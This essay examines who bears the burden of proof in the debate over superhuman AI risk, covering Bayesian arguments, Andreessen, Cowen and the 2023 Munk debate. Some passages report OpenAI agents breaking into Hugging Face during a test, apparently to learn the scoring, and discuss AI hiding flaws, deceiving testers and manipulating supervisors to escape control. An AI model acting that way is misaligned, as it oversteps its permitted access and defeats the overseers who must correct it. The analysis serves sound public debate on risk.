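# The missing evidence that superhuman AI would be safe, and who has to supply it

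## The demand for evidence and the reply that it applies to both sides

Superhuman AI means an AI system more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has yet observed one. A chess program that beats every human player is superhuman at only one task, and is usually called "narrow". Some researchers fear that people would lose control of a superhuman system and that a catastrophe would follow, possibly human extinction. Control here means the ability to direct, correct or stop the system even when that conflicts with its goals. Skeptics think the probability of such a catastrophe is near zero, or that the case for it is too weak to act on. Many of them ask for empirical evidence before taking the danger seriously. The symmetry objection is the reply that nobody has empirical evidence of safety either.

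Writers have argued about the danger of superhuman AI since at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but the debate reached a much wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that hardly anyone asked where such claims come from. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described "P(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of such an outcome, as a number people make up when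 they have too many considerations to keep in mind at once.

The psychologist Steven Pinker took the same position in a long public exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios preposterous. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

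Skeptics want evidence for two different purposes, to decide what to believe about the risk from AI and to decide what to do about it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of both. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that estimating the risk is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a claim about policy instead, that governments should keep to their existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, which is the risk it adds to that of the computer systems people already use.

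The demand for evidence and the reply to it both have some merit. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls a British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization, H. G. Wells, who announced that the end of all life was near, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war. All three predictions were wrong, so a rule that requires more than a frightening story would have worked well in these cases.

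### The objection, step by step

*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, an online post, states the objection bluntly. Skeptics like to quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence; according to the post, the extraordinary claim is that AI will be safe, and no such evidence for it exists. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pressed a related point in a 2024 essay. In numbered form the objection runs like this:

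1. Nobody should treat a claim about how superhuman AI would behave as established without empirical evidence for it. (This is the skeptic's own standard.)
2. "Superhuman AI would be dangerous" and "superhuman AI would be safe" are both claims about how superhuman AI would behave.
3. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI, so nobody has a record of one causing a catastrophe, and nobody has a record of one staying under human control.
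4. So neither claim meets the skeptic's standard, and the lack of a record does not favor safety over danger.

The first premise is the skeptic's, and someone who raises the objection need not believe it. They may well think that theory, analogy and the behavior of weaker systems all count for something. If the skeptic agrees, neither side has to provide direct evidence, and the two can compare their indirect evidence. But the skeptic cannot consistently demand direct evidence of danger while accepting indirect evidence of safety.

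The third premise will not hold forever. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But that is one domain, and the premise concerns nearly all cognitive work. The two sides also demand evidence from each other about whether anyone will ever build such a system. A critic of the forum post *the basic argument for ai safety* puts the chance at far below 1% for any single decade and wants evidence before changing that estimate. Alexander replies to this kind of skepticism that progress will eventually level off, but that nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just below human ability. The symmetry objection concerns only how a superhuman system would behave if somebody built one.

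The demand for evidence shows only that one argument for safety fails. People who worry about AI often want to establish much more. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, says it expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. To support that prediction, MIRI needs positive reasons to think such systems would escape control, and the lack of a safety record is not one of them. In *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. To justify a ban, it needs to explain how to act under uncertainty and compare the ban's drawbacks with the harm it would prevent.

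*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* overreaches in the same way. It goes beyond calling the two claims equally unsupported and concludes that danger is the ordinary claim, on the grounds that the danger follows from five "axioms": AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI with human values, resources are finite, and a smarter AI cannot be stopped. One commenter rightly answered that everybody thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test no claim would look extraordinary to the person making it. The five axioms may be true, but skeptics dispute them, and the case for demanding evidence from both sides is stronger without them.

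In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post, Alexander argues that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "so it will be fine". His position shows that one can accept this without thinking an AI catastrophe is more likely than not, since in the same post he puts the chance of avoiding one at about two in three.

### Burden of proof, for belief and for action

A skeptic may answer that being unconvinced is not a claim, and that the person with the alarming theory has the burden of proof. A burden of proof is a duty to supply reasons, and if the person who has it fails, the other side's position stands by default. Courts need such a rule because a trial must end in a verdict. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) point out in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* that law aims at a practical decision, whereas people in a discussion often want only to adjust how strongly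 they believe something, and whether that belief passes a particular threshold may not matter.

If the only aim is to get the probability right, neither side wins by default. Somebody who finds the evidence poor in both directions can say 5% or 40% and give reasons for the figure, but "nobody has convinced me" is not a reason for saying zero. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) argue similarly in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* that when truth is the sole aim, everyone needs adequate evidence for their view, including those who reject a proposition, because they believe its negation. They think even committed neutrality needs support. This argument applies to a skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe near zero, but less easily to one who says only that the case is too weak to act on.

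That second skeptic has to argue about action, where one side can bear a heavier burden of proof. Aijaz and colleagues hold that when an action would be extremely risky if some proposition were false, people considering it should usually need stronger evidence for the proposition than for its denial. Starting up a superhuman system looks like such an action, and the proposition is that the system is safe. But a ban is also an action, and it has drawbacks of its own if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

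Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely should still take a precaution against it if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a precaution causes a loss C and would avert a loss L that otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or p > C/L. If L is 200 times C, any probability above half a percent is enough. A skeptic can reply that C may be large, since it includes every medicine that arrives late, and that the precaution may avert nothing. These are fair points, but they concern the size of C and whether the precaution works, and no default rule settles either question.

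Policymakers already face this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting can leave society exposed. Casper and colleagues add that if a government delays transparency rules because the evidence for them is weak, it also delays learning what the companies know, so the evidence stays weak.

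Aijaz and colleagues also distinguish having evidence from having to produce it. If somebody says that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody expects an argument, and anyone who disagrees has to give their reasons first. This convention helps conversations along, and it can be reasonable even when everyone is only after the truth. It would let skeptics of AI danger wait for the other side's argument if the ordinary view is that AI is safe. But another commenter on *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* thinks the average person already believes AI is dangerous, in which case the optimist would have to argue first.

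### When missing evidence counts

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Either side in this dispute can make this kind of argument. "Nobody has shown that superhuman AI is dangerous, so it is safe" has the same form as "nobody has shown that people can control it, so they can't." Textbooks list the form as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some arguments of this kind are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

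The strength of an argument from missing evidence depends on how likely the evidence was to be missing in the first place. *Absence of Evidence* defines an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if the observation is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when the alternative is true. People have explored most of the world's land. If unicorns lived there, someone would very probably have found one by now, so the lack of sightings counts heavily against unicorns. It would count for little if nobody had looked. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a psychology paper, applies the same analysis to everyday learning, where an absence is most informative when people had least reason to expect it.

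Bayes' rule in odds form makes this exact. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For two hypotheses, danger and safety, and an observation E:

odds of danger after E = odds of danger before E × P(E if danger) ÷ P(E if safety)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The observation is strong evidence of safety if this ratio is far below 1, but hardly matters if it is close to 1.

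The fact skeptics cite most often is that no AI has caused a catastrophe so far, where a catastrophe means harm on the scale of a whole civilization. Let "danger" mean that future superhuman systems would escape control and cause one, and "safety" that they would not. If superhuman AI would be safe, the clean record is very likely, say 99%, which leaves a little room for some other disaster involving AI. If superhuman AI would be dangerous, the record is still very likely, say 97%, because the danger comes from abilities that today's systems do not have. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98. Someone who began with a 20% probability of danger, or odds of 0.25, now has odds of 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245, which is a probability of 19.7%.

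The inputs are illustrative, so it is worth varying them.

| Probability of danger before | Chance of a clean record if danger | Chance of a clean record if safety | Probability of danger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 99% | 19.7% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% | 0.98% |
| 20% | 50% | 99% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 99% | 2.5% |

The first two rows show that the worried and the unworried reader both end up about where they began. The last two rows are for someone whose theory of danger implies that disasters should have started by now, and the quiet years count against that theory. How much those years matter therefore depends on whether people who fear superhuman AI also expected catastrophes from weaker systems. Hubinger, at least, does not seem to expect them from today's systems. Barber (2026), in *The AI Race Has No Brake*, reports that Hubinger considers the danger from current models low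 but puts it at more than 10% for the coming decade.

If E covers only superhuman systems, the calculation is even simpler. As long as nobody has built one, "no superhuman AI has caused a catastrophe" and "no superhuman AI has stayed under control" are both certain under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 and the odds do not change, which is the symmetry objection.

Even a direct safety record can be weaker evidence than it seems. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. A vehicle that fails on average once in 100 flights will complete nine in a row about 91% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 will almost always do so. Nine good flights therefore shift the odds between those two failure rates by less than 10%. Challenger's record at least came from the same vehicle,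 whereas today's AI models are not the systems whose safety is in dispute.

The worried side has to supply evidence too. If we should expect to see the same things today whether or not the theory of danger is true, then nothing we see today can support it either, and the 20% in the table must have come from somewhere else. That is why so much of the disagreement is about priors, the probabilities people start from. We can also observe more than the lack of catastrophes. Anyone whose theory implied that every current chatbot would be openly hostile should have greatly lowered their estimate of the danger by now.

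The skeptic can also appeal to the lack of good arguments for catastrophe. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann 2017) shows that under certain conditions the lack of a good argument for a hypothesis is itself a good argument against it. This reasoning applies when a good argument would probably have been found by now if the hypothesis were true. A skeptic who has read the best case for catastrophe and found it poor can therefore reasonably consider catastrophe less likely. But the skeptic has to judge the arguments themselves to reach that conclusion, and can't simply point to the missing record.

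Skeptics have two main replies to the symmetry objection. The first is that new technology normally turns out to be safe, so the burden of proof falls on those who predict doom. The second is that some evidence of safety already exists, since people are buying AI systems and would not buy ones that failed to respond reasonably well to their wishes.

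## Andreessen and Cowen in 2023: asking for a testable theory of AI danger

Some skeptics complain that the theory of AI danger can't be tested even in principle, which would be worse than a lack of evidence so far. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm where Casado is a partner, made this complaint in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the fear that AI will kill everyone non-scientific and asked what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone could tell that a danger zone was near. He said worried people mostly answer that he can't prove it won't happen.

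That would be a bad answer, because nobody can prove that a new antibiotic will never cause a plague, and a rule against everything that might conceivably end in disaster would forbid nearly everything. But Andreessen's questions apply to anyone who makes a prediction about superhuman AI, and he makes one himself. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, which means crediting a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that animals evolved to fight for survival, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. He says AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

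### Could anything show that AI has goals?

Whether any observation could refute this claim depends on what Andreessen means by a goal. If he means a felt desire, the claim may well be true of today's systems, but no behavior could refute it, because a machine that feels nothing could behave in any way. For the same reason, the claim is little evidence of safety. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows an aircraft without any desire to hit it.

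A goal can also be an outcome that a system steers toward, changing its actions when something gets in the way. In that sense, observation can refute Andreessen's claim, and it already has, because systems that are not alive have pursued goals. Chess programs steer toward checkmate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Andreessen still has a reasonable point about evolution, because nothing in that motive suggests an animal's urge to survive or dominate, but a system can do a lot of damage without such an urge.

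Critics attacked the sentence about goals as soon as it appeared. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor's essay for Point Nine, nominated it for a prize for the most questionable assumptions in the fewest words. Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on Andreessen's essay, pointed out that it promises every child an infinitely compassionate AI tutor and a few pages later describes AI as code that wants nothing. Andreessen could reply that the tutor will act compassionately without feeling compassion, but then an AI could also act destructively without feeling malice.

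In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), Andreessen accepts one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He reasons that AI is a tool and that people use tools for good and for bad. This is sensible, but it argues from general principles without offering a falsifiable hypothesis, and he does not accept arguments of that kind about extinction.

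### What would refute the claims of safety and danger

A single superhuman AI that escaped control and caused a catastrophe would falsify the claim that "superhuman AI will be safe", because the claim covers every such system. Unfortunately, that observation would come too late to be useful. We can observe today's systems in time, but those observations prove much less. A commentary in Fortune (2024) declared that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" and cited cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Those systems have good records, but they are narrow.

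The claim that superhuman AI would be dangerous can be weak or strong. If it means only that some system might escape some day, no number of well-behaved systems could refute it, and Andreessen is right to complain that it can't be tested. MIRI's prediction of catastrophe is much stronger, and a superhuman AI that stayed under control for twenty years would count heavily against it. But someone would have to build that system, and take the risk, to find out.

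Both sides can still say in advance what they expect from weaker systems. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would escape might predict that better models will deceive their testers more often, and that training against deception will fail outside the situations it covered. An optimist might predict that better models will follow instructions more faithfully, even in situations their developers never tried. Researchers can check these predictions now. The results would also help answer Andreessen's question about the danger zone. I think that is his best question, because any company that builds these systems needs an answer to it.

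A near miss, in which a superhuman system escaped and did limited damage before people regained control, would also be informative. Skeptics can reasonably hope for such a warning, since many technologies fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. People who fear AI reply that a sufficiently clever system would behave well until people could no longer stop it. If they are right, good behavior is little evidence that a system is safe.

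In an online argument about MIRI, one participant objected that the group was more than 99% confident of doom but made no unusual predictions about what would happen before then. Someone who forecasts an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky to look. This is a strong objection to anyone that confident. Another commenter replied that a prediction is falsifiable only relative to a rival view. People who feared AI had expected general systems that act on their own, and this prediction did better than the view that AI would be a mere tool. But neither they nor people who expected the same systems to turn out well had a test that would distinguish between their views.

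The commenter then imagined the roles reversed. Optimists would have to publish long arguments, with many premises, for why AI will go well by default. A scattered group of critics would look for flaws in them, ask for a falsifiable claim, and cheer whenever a prediction failed. Long arguments are vulnerable to such criticism whatever they conclude. If a case for safety needs eight independent premises and each is 90% likely, the probability that all eight hold is about 43%. Even if a premise failed, AI could still be safe for some other reason, just as it could still be dangerous if one of MIRI's premises were false.

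### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, co-founded the blog Marginal Revolution, where he published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* in March 2023. He argues that nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He therefore recommends responding to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism.

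Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He raises the obvious objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Most living Americans have known physical safety and no radical technological change, but he argues that this period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, leaving open only whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks. He also thinks waiting would hand the lead to China, since he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He supports research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

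### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander wrote *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* in reply to Cowen's post. In it, he tries three premises that might lead from "we have no idea" to "it will be fine".

Alexander argues that uncertainty about AI is no reason to assume it is safe. If a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. Base rates don't settle the question either, so the fact that few things could kill all of humanity doesn't justify starting near zero and moving only for a strong argument, which nobody can have when everything is uncertain. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times and wiped it out each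 time, which suggests about 100%. Anyone who uses either rate has to argue that it is the relevant one.

Alexander rejects the argument that extinction has a 1% probability because it is only one of a hundred possible futures. He replies that anyone can lower that figure by inventing more harmless futures, and that nothing makes the futures on such a list equally likely. Extinction could also come about in many ways, so Cowen's remark that every specific scenario is unlikely does not show that extinction is unlikely. If there were 100 mutually exclusive ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a probability of 0.1%, the total would be 10%.

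Another possible rule is that a claim nobody can prove gets a probability of zero. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors found no study showing that the virus spread between people and told everyone to relax, even though there was also no evidence that it couldn't spread.

I think Alexander is right about all three, but his own rule for complete ignorance is no better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%, and needs a specific argument for any other figure. But AI will kill everyone, only some people, or nobody. Exactly one of these is true, yet the rule gives each of them 50%, which adds up to 150%. Complete ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies a figure near zero. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule for his own 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot.

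The fallacy fairly describes what Cowen says about belief. He says that nobody can foresee these futures, which is inconsistent with calling extinction a distant possibility and expecting the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. Leopold Aschenbrenner points out in For Our Posterity that Cowen had also considered recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly are the ones now worried about control. Predicting how capable a model will be is easier than predicting its effects on the world, but their success is still evidence against the claim that no one can see ahead.

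The fallacy misdescribes why Cowen wants to go ahead. Alexander quotes the warning about pessimism and then the call to take the plunge, but omits the reasons between them, including the benefits, China, and the claim that standing still is impossible. Someone unsure whether a plane will land can still sensibly board it if the airport is on fire. But boarding may be wise if the chance of a crash is 1% and foolish if it is one in three, so Cowen still needs a rough probability, and radical uncertainty does not provide one. The end of a calm period also doesn't make every way forward equally dangerous, because extinction is permanent and a country's loss of its leading position may not be.

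### The missing model

In April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, Cowen asked for a refereed paper in a leading journal with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk from AI is fairly high. GPT-4 could not name one, and neither could the people he asked. He argued that if the risk were 30% or more, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanism, and that people who think the whole future is at stake should be obsessed with doing so. He conceded that the lack of such a paper does not make the claims about AI risk wrong.

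Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, gave one reason why such a theory might be missing even if the danger is real. In a comment that Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution (2023), he agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. If few people have tried, the lack of papers is weaker evidence against the danger. Ngo also doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to show that AI systems seeking power against human wishes is a credible scientific hypothesis, which he thought would justify further research whether its probability was 10% or 90%.

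Cowen repeated his challenge in May on the podcast EconTalk. According to the excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he said that COVID and climate change have models that people can test against data, but that twenty years of serious discussion of AI risk had not produced a single such model. He also finds the worriers too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state, according to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023).

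In the simplest model of an epidemic such as COVID, if each patient infects R others, one case leads to R^n new cases in the nth round of infection. With R = 2, the tenth round brings 1,024 new cases, while with R = 0.9 the outbreak dies out. Mathematicians could write this model down before COVID existed, but they needed data from patients to estimate R. Anyone can also write equations for a superhuman AI and its supervisors, but nobody has such a system from which to estimate the numbers.

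One commenter on Cowen's challenge built a small model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. The commenter reports that Cowen thought the model was cool but not actual evidence. Cowen was right that it isn't evidence, because the collapse follows from the modeler's assumptions. But a model in which oversight always keeps up with deception would be no better as evidence of safety, and Cowen doesn't offer any model of safety.

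Another commenter made a more promising suggestion, which was to model how much a system gains from each round of improving itself. In the video game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore patches are full. A compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also help improve itself, but it doesn't take off like this. The commenter asked which case AI resembles, and suggested checking whether the model implies that a self-improving AI should have destroyed us in 1982. Researchers can run this kind of check without building anything dangerous. It would rule out some theories of doom, though a model that passed could still be wrong about superhuman systems.

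### What they have argued since

Andreessen and Cowen appeared together in March 2024, and according to the summary in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a better economy and a safer world are possible only if America leads. On January 5, 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued a June 2023 conversation, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a description that still calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

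Cowen still holds that stopping AI is not an option. In his March 2026 column in The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", he warned that America's enemies will not put brakes on AI development. When a friend asked that summer what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." He has become less attached to the research paper, the format he once demanded. In May 2026 he imagined AI replacing the single canonical paper with a "meta-paper" that answers any question about its subject, according to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026).

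Cowen also signed a 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that economists and policymakers must act now to build "incentives, guardrails and institutions". On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane complained that the signatories admit they don't understand what AI will do and want to steer it anyway. Cowen had made a similar complaint to people who fear extinction. The podcast describes the statement as being about jobs and growth, so Cowen has not contradicted himself, but he evidently accepts that some preparation makes sense before the effects are clear.

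By September 2026 Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Matthew Yglesias replied in Slow Boring that, to an investor, people who fear AI and wild optimists are making the same prediction, that it will be enormously powerful. The opposite bet is that AI is a bubble. Share prices can therefore help test whether AI will be powerful, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control it, and nobody can collect on a bet that pays out after human extinction.

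## The Munk debate of 2023: is safe engineering the default?

At a debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, Yann LeCun explained how people would make a superhuman AI safe, which neither Andreessen nor Cowen had done. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who had helped lead a public call to pause AI development. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute.

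Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers emailed ballots. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the vote swung three points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners. A commenter on von Wendt's forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) copied the final tally from the organizers' page as 64% for and 36% against, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most voters still disagreed with them. Von Wendt adds that nobody knows how many people returned their ballots, so the swing may only reflect who replied.

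### Tegmark's demand for evidence of safety

In his rebuttal, Tegmark noted that two-thirds of the audience already considered AI an existential threat, and asked for extraordinary evidence that it was not. He later compared AI with medicine, according to Video Highlight's automatic summary of the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and Tegmark wanted AI developers to meet the same requirement.

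One commenter on von Wendt's post accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof. This is a fair complaint about his first demand, because the side that proposes a motion conventionally has to argue for it, and the audience's opinions are not evidence about AI. If 67% had voted the other way, Tegmark would probably not have agreed that he needed extraordinary evidence. But the comparison with medicine is about what companies may do, not what the audience should believe, and a regulator can refuse to approve a pill without believing that it is poisonous.

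The motion did not specify how likely a threat had to be to count. Another forum post, *Munk debate on AI*, quotes Tegmark as saying his side was arguing only that the risk was "not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". Both claims would be true if the risk were one in a million.

LeCun also compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, by von Wendt's account. This is a very strong claim. The probability that superhuman AI causes a catastrophe is the probability that somebody builds it multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. LeCun has no doubt that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence. If the first probability is close to 1, the second has to be about one in 100 million. Even if the first is only 10%, the second can't be higher than one in 10 million. LeCun therefore needs very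 good positive reasons to expect safety.

### How LeCun expects AI to become safe

Before the debate, LeCun told its moderator, Griffiths, that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. Nobody has designed human-level AI yet, he argued, so nobody can say what its safety features will be. Engineers later put enormous resources into making turbojets reliable, and people now fly without worrying. LeCun expects AI to require the same kind of long and difficult work.

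He also thinks there will be time to do it, because he expects machines to become superintelligent gradually rather than all at once. In his view, engineers will first build something about as smart as a mouse, run it on an isolated computer where they can turn it off, and correct its behavior before building something smarter. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compares the scenario his opponents fear to putting a thousand people on an untested jet and sending it across the Atlantic, which he says would be stupid and is not how engineers work.

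LeCun proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system would use a world model to predict the results of its possible actions, then choose actions that it predicts will achieve the goal people have given it without violating a set of safety constraints. LeCun would also build in emotions such as empathy and leave out any desire to dominate, which he thinks comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence.

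If the engineering fails and AI can't be made safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He cited as a precedent the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous. People will not want dangerous machines, he told Griffiths, so only somebody with bad intentions has an incentive to build them. Malicious developers don't worry him much, because he expects the good people to be more numerous and better funded, and to have more powerful AI.

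If LeCun is right, safety is the default, because people will either make superhuman AI safe or decide not to have it.

### How jets became safe

The turbojet argument explains why nobody can yet demonstrate that superhuman AI would be safe, but it isn't evidence that such AI will be safe. A promise in 1930 that turbojets would be safe would have been a correct guess, but the same promise about hydrogen airships would have been wrong, because engineers never made them safe enough. Passenger airlines gave up on hydrogen airships after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. That supports LeCun's view that people abandon machines they can't make safe, although in this case they did so only after a disaster.

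Jet airliners also became safe partly because some of them crashed. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in flight within three months of each other, killing everyone on board. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurized the cabin of another Comet in a tank of water until it burst. They concluded that the metal had cracked from fatigue, and manufacturers applied the findings to later aircraft. The accidents left people alive to investigate them and time to ground the remaining planes. If a superhuman AI escaped control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. In his opening statement, Tegmark similarly accepted that repeated refinement works for less powerful technologies but argued that it does not work for superhuman AI.

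LeCun's best answer is that people will build AI gradually. The failures of a mouse-level system are survivable, and engineers can correct the design before anything more dangerous exists. *Munk debate on AI* defends this as perhaps the most realistic approach to safety. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was a survivable failure, since METR could investigate it afterwards and the developers had a chance to learn from it.

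But engineers can only correct a flaw they notice. Suppose they build ten generations of AI, each smarter than the last, and all ten share one dangerous flaw. If the engineers have an independent 50% chance of noticing the flaw in each generation, the chance that they miss it in all ten is about 0.1%. If they have a 5% chance per generation, the chance that they miss it in all ten is about 60%. And if the flaw affects a system's behavior only once the system can resist correction, the earlier generations will never reveal it, however many there are.

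A clever AI might also hide such a flaw on purpose, which no aircraft can do. In Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, Erez Firt, who manages a center for the humanities and AI at the University of Haifa and the Technion, agrees that engineers could proceed from a cat-level system to a dog-level one and then to a human-level one. But he warns that an intelligent system could escape its test environment by manipulating the people who supervise it. LeCun told the BBC that even a highly advanced AI will run in a data center with an off switch, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. This safeguard has the same weakness, because it helps only if somebody sees a reason to use the switch while it still works.

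### The solution nobody had built

LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution to the safety problem but had not built it, "so we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." By his own account, he had no empirical evidence that his design was safe.

Bengio replied that if LeCun was proposing solutions to the safety problem, he must believe there was a problem to solve. They may have meant different things by "threat". A driver crossing a bridge can reasonably ignore the danger of collapse because engineers have dealt with it, but the engineers could not ignore it when they designed the bridge. LeCun spoke like the driver, although nobody had yet designed a safe superhuman AI.

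The design depends on constraints that cover everything that matters and a world model that correctly predicts whether an action will violate them. People don't yet know how to guarantee either. Bengio told Griffiths that research in economics and AI suggests it is very hard to ask a machine for exactly what we intend. Firt doubts that built-in emotions would help, because an AI without a human body or upbringing would probably not have human emotions.

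LeCun gave his best answer to this kind of worry in an earlier conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He called it a very strong assumption that people will be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to give them good objectives. Developers don't have to understand a system thoroughly to build it, though. If they did, it would be strange for them not to know how to direct it. LeCun himself told Griffiths that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe". He expects a better design to fix this, but the builders of these systems still made them capable before they knew how to make them controllable.

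### Buyers and builders

The claim that nobody will buy dangerous machines is strongest when the buyer is the one in danger. An airline has good reason to avoid a jet that crashes, but a company might buy an AI that raises its profits and adds slightly to a risk that everyone shares. During the debate, Bengio compared AI developers to fossil fuel companies, which hid the harm they did to protect their profits. Tegmark thinks competition would push even reluctant buyers to give up control, because companies and armies that keep humans in charge would lose to those that don't.

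LeCun can reply that governments already deal with this problem in aviation by requiring safety tests. He seems to want something similar for AI. According to Video Highlight, he said in the debate that developers should test the technology for safety before they deploy it. But if safety depends on such a rule, buyers' demand isn't enough to produce it. The rule would require the developer to show that the product is safe before deploying it, which is close to what Tegmark was asking for.

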